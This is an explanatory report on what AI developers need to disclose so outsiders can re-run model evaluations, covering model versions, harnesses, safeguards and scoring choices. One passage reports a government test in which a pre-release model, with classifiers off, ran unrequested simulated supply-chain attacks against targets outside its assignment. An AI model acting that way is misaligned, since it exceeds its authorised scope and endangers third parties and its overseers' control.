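# What a frontier AI developer must disclose so that outsiders can re-run its evaluations

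## What does it take to re-run an evaluation?

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring its output. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish these scores when they release a model, usually in a document called a model report, system card or model card. A typical entry consists of the name of a test and a percentage, which is not enough information for an outsider to re-run the test and check the result.

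Several groups want to re-run developers' evaluations. Independent researchers do their own testing to compare models on equal terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs its evaluations with the same documented settings for every model. Governments have institutes for testing models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Regulators also have an interest. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as noted in *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Rival developers have a commercial reason, because a launch announcement tends to compare the new model's scores with its competitors'.

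People use evaluation results to inform deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims about what models can do, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds procurement to that list. Reuel and colleagues gathered roughly 100,000 reported results on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases.

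Developers don't necessarily inflate their scores. When Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, most of the developers' own figures were close to its results. Two honest parties can also get different results by running "the same" test in different ways, and a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the difference comes from that or from exaggeration.

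### One run, step by step

An evaluation run takes a model once through a fixed set of test items, each a single question or task, and produces a score. The harness is the software that sends the items to the model, collects the outputs and has them scored. Inspect, the harness that UK AISI maintains and Epoch AI uses, splits the work into a dataset of items, a "solver" that produces an answer to each item and a "scorer" that marks the answer. The examples in UK AISI's *Tutorial* show how many choices each part involves.

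The harness first puts the item into a prompt, the text the model receives. For a mathematics test in the tutorial, the prompt includes instructions to solve the problem and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". For a multiple-choice test, the harness shuffles the answer options using the number 42 as a seed (a starting point for the random number generator), so that the order is the same on every run. Epoch AI compared how four public harnesses present the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and found that all four used different wording. One included an instruction to "think step by step" before answering, one had a near-equivalent, and two had no such instruction.

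The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Sampling parameters control the draw. The best known is temperature, and lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly. The four harnesses in Epoch AI's comparison had default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much they reason before they answer, and every run has some cap on output length.

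In simple tests, the model's answer goes straight to marking. Other tests use a scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control loop) to turn the model into an agent that works through a task over many turns. In one of the tutorial's examples, the model must find a hidden string of text on a sealed-off Linux machine. It reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. It may submit up to three answers, and the harness stops it after thirty messages. Someone who allows one submission and a hundred messages is running a different test under the same name. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together. That seems right, and it means a report that names only the model leaves out part of what the developer tested.

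Re-running an evaluation also requires the grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether an output is correct. A simple grading program extracts the answer from the model's text and compares it with the expected one, and either step can go wrong. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* page gives the example of a grader that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. When correct answers can take many forms, evaluators often use a language model as the grader. In Inspect's standard model grader, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model, so an outsider who keeps the default can end up with a different grader for each model tested. For agents, the grader may ignore the text altogether. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, but it has succeeded only if the reservation is in the database.

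Finally, the harness combines the marks into a score, and the developer has to choose how. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving a given task on each attempt and gets three attempts. The average over attempts is 75%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A developer could report any of these figures as "the score".

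### A test of 500 questions

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 80% on a test, with 400 of 500 answers marked correct. Each question has a short correct answer, and the model may write and run Python code before answering. The model report gives only the name of the test and the 80% score. The table lists the choices an outsider would have to make to repeat the test, with two defensible options for each.

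| Choice | One reasonable guess | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The original 500 | A later edition with faulty questions corrected |
| Model version | The version from launch day | Whatever the product name points to this month |
| Access | The developer's own service | A cloud company that hosts the same model |
| Safeguards | On, as customers get them | Off, by arrangement with the developer |
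| Prompt | The question alone | The question plus instructions on reasoning and format |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning effort | The default | The highest setting |
| Tool use | Ten runs of Python per question | No limit |
| Memory for the Python machine | A hard ceiling | Room for short overruns |
| Grader | An exact match with the expected answer | A second model that compares meanings |
| Failed calls to the model | Wrong answers | Try again until an answer comes |
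| Attempts per question | One | Eight, averaged |
| Harness release | The current one | The one from the month of the developer's test |

(Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers and filters that restrict what a deployed model will do.) Thirteen choices with two options each make 8,192 different tests, and the table doesn't list every choice separately. The prompt may include a separate system message, sampling has parameters besides temperature, and a grading model has its own version and prompt.

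An outsider often can't fill the gaps in a developer's disclosure from the paper that introduced the test. According to Epoch AI, practitioners no longer use the code released with GPQA-Diamond and instead write their own version inside a larger harness. The problem is worse for agent benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, found no agent benchmark that fully disclosed its harness, mainly because the papers identified software images by labels whose contents can change later.

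An outsider also can't assume that the developer ran every problem in a test. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that gets 382 answers right scores 80% if the developer divides by 477 and 76% if it divides by 500.

### What counts as a re-run

In a re-run, an outsider repeats a reported evaluation with the same model, items, software and settings. Re-grading is a smaller job, in which the outsider marks the model's stored answers again without asking it any questions. In a new test, the outsider tests the same claim, such as that the model is good at mathematics, with different questions or a different method.

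The usual scientific terms do not reliably distinguish these, so this report uses "re-run" to avoid confusion. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the other team builds everything itself. Until 2020 it used the two labels the other way round (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability" for the case with the same data, code and model.

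Each exercise can catch different mistakes. Re-grading needs only the log, which is the stored record of a run's configuration, inputs, outputs, tool calls and grades. Inspect has a command for re-grading, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to mark the same stored answers with several graders in turn. Re-grading would expose a faulty grader in the 500-question test, but it would not show that the developer had picked the best of five runs.

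A new test can cast doubt on a claim but rarely on a particular figure. According to its Chinese developer's data, DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as American models released some two months earlier. CAISI, using a set of tests that included non-public ones, found it about as capable as an American model released about eight months earlier. The developer of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI built. The developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or CAISI's questions may measure a somewhat different skill. Either way, these comparisons don't show whether a developer's own procedure produces its published score, and checking that requires a re-run.

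Even a perfect re-run may not produce a score of 80%. The model samples its answers at random, so it may get a question right in March and wrong in April, and some variation remains even at temperature 0. Agent runs diverge further because each command changes what the model sees next. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, comes with its code, prompts and stored runs, but warns that a repetition will not recover the same transcripts turn for turn. It provides the stored runs so that others can at least repeat the grading.

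Most outsiders use a frontier model over the internet, on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. The provider may update the model while keeping its name, change how it runs or withdraw it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera conclude that a repetition succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, and that language models cannot meet a demand for identical output. The same standard is sensible for the 500 questions. If the re-run ends at 79% or 81%, nothing has gone wrong, and we can calculate how large a difference would indicate a problem.

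### When a disclosure is necessary

A developer could publish far more detail about a run than outsiders need to repeat it. One workable rule is that an element belongs in the minimum disclosure if leaving it out would make a re-run impossible, or would let the results of two careful, honest re-runs differ by more than chance. The teams doing these re-runs know what they are doing and want the right answer, but each has to fill the gap with a guess it could defend, as in the table, and different guesses can move their results apart.

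Some elements easily meet this standard. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The Chinese developer MiniMax claims a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one that most outsiders would try first. Less obvious settings can matter too. Anthropic traced a discrepancy in its scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to memory limits. Its system killed a task as soon as it exceeded its allotment, so a brief spike could fail a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

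Other elements, such as prompt wording and temperature, may not belong in the minimum disclosure. Epoch AI varied both on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. But this is weak evidence that wording and temperature don't affect scores, because it comes from one model on one simple test, and a six-point gap would be harder to attribute to chance on 500 questions. Whether an element belongs in the minimum therefore depends partly on the length of the test, since longer tests can detect smaller differences.

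Epoch AI observes that many of these variables seem not to matter in isolation but add up. A developer could omit five settings, each worth one point, and correctly argue that each omission alone makes no detectable difference. The two honest teams might still end up five points apart. The rule therefore has to apply to all of a model report's omissions taken together, as well as to each one.

Outsiders cannot re-run the evaluation if the developer keeps the 500 questions private or has withdrawn the version of the model that it tested.

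## Which model was tested?

To re-run the 500-question test, an outsider has to give the questions to the model the developer tested. The public knows models by product names such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but software requests them by a model identifier through an API, an interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its answers. Some identifiers always lead to the same snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the developer can redirect to a newer version. Anyone who copies an alias from a model report may therefore test a version made after the developer published its score.

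### Fixed identifiers and aliases

A date in a model's identifier used to be a good sign that the identifier referred to a snapshot. For example, `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is the version of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 7 August 2025, and `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29 September 2025. The same names without dates were aliases. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release.

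Anthropic dropped the dates from its model identifiers with the Claude 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic does not change its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or its configuration, and an updated version gets a new identifier. But `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which has the same format, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says people commonly mistake its newer undated identifiers for pointers to the latest version, an easy mistake because the rule changed between 4.5 and 4.6.

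The names of OpenAI's newest models have no dates either, and its promise is less explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says snapshots let customers lock in a version to keep its performance and behavior consistent. The only snapshot or alias it lists for the model is `gpt-6-astra`, which suggests that the name points to a fixed version for now. If OpenAI later adds a second Astra snapshot, the undated name could become an alias for the newer one, as undated names were for earlier models.

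Other OpenAI names are designed to change which model they point to. `chat-latest` points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Suppose someone ran half of the 500 questions on 6 October and the rest on 8 October. If the old model would score 76% and the new one 82%, the run would score about 79%, which is neither model's score. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that an earlier alias of this kind, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, was risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

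Google sorts its model identifiers into stable, preview, experimental and latest. It says stable models "usually don't change", which allows for exceptions. A name ending in "latest" switches to each new release of that type of model, which can be a stable, preview or experimental version. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before a breaking change to one of these aliases, but a change that doesn't break users' software can still alter an evaluation score.

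| Identifier | Developer | What it leads to | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Anthropic | One dated snapshot | The same model for the life of the identifier |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Anthropic | One undated snapshot | The same model for the life of the identifier |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Anthropic | The newest snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 | Only that it stays within Sonnet 4.5 |
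| `gpt-6-astra` | OpenAI | The only listed snapshot | Consistent performance and behavior |
| `chat-latest` | OpenAI | A model currently in ChatGPT | Regular updates |
| `gemini-3.6-flash` | Google | One stable model | That it usually doesn't change |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google | The newest release of Gemini Flash | Notice of breaking changes |

The same model can also have different identifiers on different platforms. For example, Amazon's cloud service puts "anthropic." in front of Claude names. The developer should therefore report where it ran the test and which identifier it used. Even a fixed identifier covers only the model, and developers can change the software that serves it.

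### The tested version and the released version

Developers run many evaluations before release because they use the results to decide whether and how to release the model. The final version may not exist yet, so they test a checkpoint, a saved state of the model that may be trained further. This is legitimate, and hard to avoid for safety tests, but it becomes a problem when a developer reports the checkpoint's score under the product's name.

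OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example. OpenAI announced this reasoning model in December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had measured 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used about 172 times as much compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again, and it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The drop overstates the difference between the two models because the December runs also drew at least six answers per puzzle. But the name "o3" gave readers no way to tell that the 87.5% came from a model they would never be able to use.

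Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a similar problem in April 2025. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, enough for second place, on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd once LMArena had collected votes on it. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", which disclosed that the two versions differed but not by how much. Outsiders couldn't find that out until the released version had its own rating.

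A model's version can also change from one report to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with older models, but OpenAI warns that it may have used later versions of them than it tested at their launch. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have one score in its own launch report and another in Astra's, with both correct. To re-run the comparison, an outsider needs a version identifier for every model in the table, including the older ones.

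A product name may cover several models at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Typing the 500 questions into ChatGPT would have tested a mixture of the two, in proportions the user couldn't see. An API name can also point to one of several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, and the identifier `gpt-5.6` leads to Sol. If a report says only "GPT-5.6", readers have to guess whether the developer meant Sol.

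### Safeguards on or off

Only some safeguards are built into the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so models with and without it are different checkpoints. Classifiers and filters are separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs, and a developer can switch them off without changing the weights. A snapshot identifier specifies which refusal training the model has had but gives little information about the classifiers. Anthropic says it may change safety classifiers, among other things, while an identifier stays the same.

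Classifiers can have a large effect on scores for tests on sensitive subjects. Suppose the 500 questions were about chemistry and the developer got its 80% with the classifiers off. An outsider uses the public API, where a classifier blocks 50 of the questions and the grader marks them wrong. If the model would have answered 80% of the blocked questions correctly, the outsider loses 40 correct answers and gets 72%. The outsider would get 70% if the model would have answered all 50 correctly, and 80% if it would have failed them all. So even an outsider who knows how many questions the classifier blocked can only narrow the original score to a range.

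A model with safeguards sometimes scores higher than the same model without them, as happened in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1. McCaslin and colleagues, whose proposed reporting standard is discussed below, suggest that training a model to answer everything may also make it less capable. An outsider who knows only that the developer tested a version without safeguards therefore can't be sure whether to correct the score up or down.

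Safeguards may vary between tests in the same model report. For Astra, OpenAI ran its tests of challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves, and its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group. These choices make sense for their purpose, and OpenAI states them, but one sentence about safeguards at the front of the report would not have been enough to describe them.

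Ordinary customers can't reproduce most of these conditions. OpenAI monitors Astra's agent work in supported API requests for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. It has also trained Astra to be more cautious about what it answers when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. OpenAI might well flag someone who sends hundreds of hacking questions in an afternoon, and the re-run would then change how the model answers.

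The UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 results on Astra came from a pre-release version tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they depend on) that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The public can't repeat this test on the released Astra. If an outsider built the same simulation and saw no attacks, the reason could be that OpenAI had trained the behavior away before release, that a classifier had blocked it, or that the institute's figure was wrong. The outsider couldn't determine which, because both the model version and the classifier setting would differ from the original test.

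Approved defenders can get closer to the tested model than other outsiders can, because OpenAI offers them models it trained for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. But these are separate models with their own identifiers, so a result from one would not confirm or refute a result from a pre-release Astra.

### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of its criteria deals with model versions. At minimum, a developer must state

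- which instances of the model it tested,
- whether any of them was identical to the version it deployed, with a label on those that were, and
- whether each instance had the full set of deployment safeguards or a reduced one.

The developer can describe the versions once, but it must label every evaluation with the version tested. Meeting the minimum earns half a point, or the full point if the developer tested the deployed version. If it tested only other versions, it must also estimate how their capabilities differ from those of the deployed model to earn the full point.

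No established method exists for this estimate, and the standard allows almost any reasonable one. A developer could run both versions on a test that neither has mastered and compare the scores. Or it could describe how the training of the two versions differed, for example in length, and what effect that probably had. A brief description in words is enough.

A separate, more detailed criterion on safeguards requires the developer to name the ones that were active in each evaluation, such as safety training or content classifiers, and to say whether its testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried or explain why they didn't. Where refusals affected the results, the developer should say how much, for instance by giving the number of questions the model refused. If a developer reported a score of 72%, with 50 of 500 questions blocked by its classifiers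 and marked wrong, readers could work out that the model would have scored between 72% and 82% without the blocks.

Llama 4 Maverick is a useful check on the version criterion, even though LMArena has nothing to do with chemistry. Meta said that it had used an experimental version, which covers part of the minimum. For full credit, it also needed to estimate how much that version differed from the released one. Scores for both versions on the same test would have warned readers about the gap. Saying that the released version was "somewhat less optimised for chat" might also have earned full credit, but it would not have prepared readers for a drop of thirty places.

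The criterion also doesn't require an identifier that outsiders can use to request the same model for a re-run. McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting describes an invented model called Apex 2.7, with a timestamp for each version, accurate to the second. The developer says that the later version is identical to the public release, which readers need to know to interpret the result. But outsiders can't use a timestamp to request a model through an API. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly to help outsiders judge evidence about dangerous capabilities, and they acknowledge that some results will be impossible to replicate because they involve private versions of models. Where the tested version is public, the developer can add the identifier in one line.

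### When the developer withdraws the model

Even a perfect identifier doesn't help outsiders re-run an evaluation if the model is no longer available. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, a code-writing model, about three days later. The shutdown would have made it impossible to re-run the experiments in many published papers that depended on Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI let them keep using the model through its research access program.

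Notice periods are much longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Preview models may get only about two weeks' notice. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is half the notice it promises for generally available models.

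Even with longer notice, a model may be available for less than two years. OpenAI has scheduled `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `o3-2025-04-16` to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 and 20 months after the dates in their names. After that, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat Epoch AI's comparison of scaffolds on GPT-5, or give o3 the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI skipped. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with OpenAI's sales team. This is realistic for a large company but probably not for a doctoral student.

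Requests to a model that Google has retired typically return an error, according to Google's *model versions* page. A model can also become unavailable to new users well before it is retired. On 18 September 2026, to preserve capacity, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google still serves these models and has not deprecated them, but a researcher who opens an account today to check a Gemini 2.5 result will not get access, though a colleague with an older account may.

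Anthropic went further than a notice period in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to let the public use those models, but an old Claude evaluation could in principle be re-run if Anthropic agreed to load the model again and still had software that could run it. If a developer deletes a model's weights, nobody can re-run its evaluations, whatever the model report disclosed.

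Outsiders can re-run a model report's evaluations only until the developer shuts the model down. A developer that knows the shutdown date could print it next to the model's identifier. OpenAI already makes shutdown dates available through its API, so this would take little work.

### Open weights and file hashes

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, which the developer can't later withdraw. A hash can identify the exact version. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer publishes the hash next to the model's score, an outsider can compute the hash of the downloaded file in minutes and check whether it matches.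 Unlike an API identifier, the hash doesn't depend on a promise from the developer, and it will work just as well in twenty years.

Large models come as many files, so a complete disclosure lists a hash for each one. The list should include the small files that specify how to split text into tokens and how to format a conversation, because changing them can change the model's answers even if the weights are identical. Hashes also distinguish the original model from compressed versions, which other people often distribute under nearly the same name. If Meta had published hashes for the Maverick version it used on LMArena, anyone with the downloaded files could have seen on the first day that their hashes didn't match.

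To benefit from a hash of the weights, outsiders have to run the model on hardware they control. If they use a cloud company's copy, they have to trust the company about which files it loaded. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, so many researchers rely on cloud companies anyway. The hash also doesn't cover any classifiers the developer had running during its own test, since these are separate software and may not come with the download.

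Developers of closed models could publish hashes too. The public would have no file to compare them with, but an auditor who later gained access to the stored weights could check that the developer had kept the version named in its report. If the developer also committed to preserving weights, outsiders would have some assurance that an old evaluation could still be properly re-run. A matching hash wouldn't prove that the developer had used that file to get its score.

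## Which software and which version of the test produced the score?

An outsider who has found the right model also needs the same edition of the questions and the same harness, the software that gives the model the questions and marks its answers. Two teams can both report a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, after running noticeably different tests. Three open harnesses illustrate how to identify evaluation software precisely.

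### Three open harnesses

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, built lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval, to run any test on any language model. Its developers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) that they leave the choice of tests to the user but give each test a default set-up. Where practice varies, they prefer the procedure that people who train models agree on or, failing that, the official code from the test's creators. A configuration file holds a test's settings, and users can change the prompt by editing one line. To tell others what they ran, users share this file and the version of lm-eval they used.

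Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) includes its own selection of tests and is meant for comparing models under the same conditions. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), every model gets the same simple prompts, and Stanford publishes all the raw prompts and predictions. Stanford objected that developers had reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, citing a Google blog post about Gemini Ultra as an example. Users can specify the exact HELM code they ran by its commit, a saved version with its own hash. For example, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) identifies the HELM code behind its results as commit `cab5d89`.

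Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, is the most flexible of the three. The *Inspect* documentation defines a task as a Python function that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, so a task can be anything from a list of questions to an agent working in an isolated container. Over 200 ready-made evaluations are available, many of them in a separate package called Inspect Evals. Inspect's release number therefore doesn't identify which version of a test's code was run, and it may not identify the questions either. One example in the documentation loads SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by name from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, without specifying a version. If the owner edits the dataset, the same code will load different questions.

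| Harness | Built for | How a task is defined | Prompts | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | Running any test on any model | A configuration file | A default based on common practice, which users can change | The configuration file and the library version |
| HELM | Comparing models on a chosen set of tests | A test from Stanford's selection | The same standard prompts for all models | The code commit |
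| Inspect | Frontier evaluations, including agents | A Python function with dataset, solver and scorer | Whatever the task's code contains | The Inspect release, the commit of the task's code and the dataset version |

Version numbers matter because maintainers keep changing the software. Inspect's changelog lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. The 6 October release fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever clean-up left the expected answer empty, as could happen if the answer was only punctuation. The 9 October release changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun". The 31 October release rejects blank answer options, which could shift the letters of the other options. Any given fix will leave most evaluations unaffected, but an outsider who knows only that the developer used Inspect can't check which fixes applied.

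### How one question gets different marks

MMLU has a question about how glucose gets into muscle cells. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option B is "only in the presence of insulin". The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 20%, "B" 15%, "C" and "D" 5% each, and "The", which would start a full-sentence answer, 40%.

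A model might give A, the correct answer to an MMLU question, a higher probability than B, C or D, but still be most likely to begin its response with "The". MMLU's original code marks the model correct because it compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM's code in 2023 marked it wrong because it compared the token the model would have produced, "The", with "A".

The lm-eval code of January 2023 compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. A full answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model gives the letter A a probability of 20% and the letter B 15%, and the text after each letter has a probability of 1% for A and 4% for B. Then A gets 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 and B gets 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006. If A is correct and C and D score lower than B, the harness takes B as the model's answer and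 marks it wrong.

Multiplying token probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage, so some implementations adjust for length. If A has 12 tokens and B has 9, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.002^(1/12) ≈ 0.60 for A and 0.006^(1/9) ≈ 0.57 for B, so A wins again. Evaluators can also let the model finish its sentence and have a program search the text for an answer.

| Method | What the harness finds | Mark |
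|---|---|---|
| Compare the four letters | A at 20%, B at 15% | Correct |
| Take the most likely token | "The" | Wrong |
| Compare the full answers | B at 0.006, A at 0.002 | Wrong |
| Compare the full answers, adjusted for length | A at 0.60, B at 0.57 | Correct |
| Search the text for a letter | "The answer is A" | Correct |
| Search the text for a line starting with "ANSWER:" | Nothing | Wrong |

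None of these programs has a bug. Comparing only the letters gives the model credit for knowledge it wouldn't have expressed in the right format. The stricter methods test knowledge and format together, which may be what the evaluator wants.

Hugging Face measured the effect in 2023, after users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on its public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. It ran the original code, HELM and lm-eval on eight open models. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with lm-eval. Falcon-40B scored lower than that model with the original code and HELM, but higher with lm-eval, at 52.7%. Some weaker models did better with lm-eval than with the original code. Falcon-7B scored 25.4% with the original code, about what guessing would achieve, and 35.0% with lm-eval. An outsider therefore couldn't convert one kind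 of MMLU score into another by adding a fixed number of points. The three prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices:" came before the options, so the marking rule may not account for the whole gap.

The maintainers of lm-eval then changed its MMLU code to match the original, so "MMLU, run with lm-eval" refers to different tests depending on when in 2023 someone ran it. Users in a Hugging Face discussion also blamed a particular lm-eval commit for splitting prompts and answers into tokens in a way that lowered LLaMA models' scores. They reported that scores looked normal after two fixes.

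Biderman and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the question format. In their "cloze" format, the harness compares the probabilities of the answer texts. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists lettered options and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, switching from the cloze format to the MMLU format raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. The error margins were below three points, so chance doesn't explain these differences.

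They also tried to work out which format the developers of the Mistral and Llama models had used for their ARC scores, since the technical reports apparently didn't state it. They concluded that it must have been the MMLU format, because it gave scores consistent with the published ones. That is a sensible inference, but if outsiders choose the set-up that reproduces the developer's number, they can no longer use the result as evidence that the number is right.

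Two harnesses can grade every answer identically and still report different scores. MMLU's official code averages over all the questions, but some people average the scores of the 57 subjects instead, which gives small subjects the same weight as large ones. According to Biderman and colleagues, this choice changes results by several percentage points, and reports often omit it.

These experiments used models that are now weak. Developers of closed models often don't let outsiders see token probabilities, so evaluators of frontier models mostly have to parse text. Newer models also follow formats more reliably, and Epoch AI found no clear effect when it varied the prompt wording for gpt-oss. A single line of prompt text is therefore less likely to explain a 20-point gap today than it was in 2023, though a scaffold can easily explain a gap of that size.

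### The scaffold

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the largest recent example. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, replacing them with shorter summaries.

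Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning-effort settings. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. A developer that tested only with the adapter could conclude in good faith that the effort setting wasn't worth reporting, and an outsider using the Standard harness could then be off by dozens of points.

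OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism two months earlier. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with the official harness and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs on Astra support it.

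The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web admits that it published this comparison too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's launch page also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't name a harness, but ARC Prize measured that figure with the Provider Adapter.

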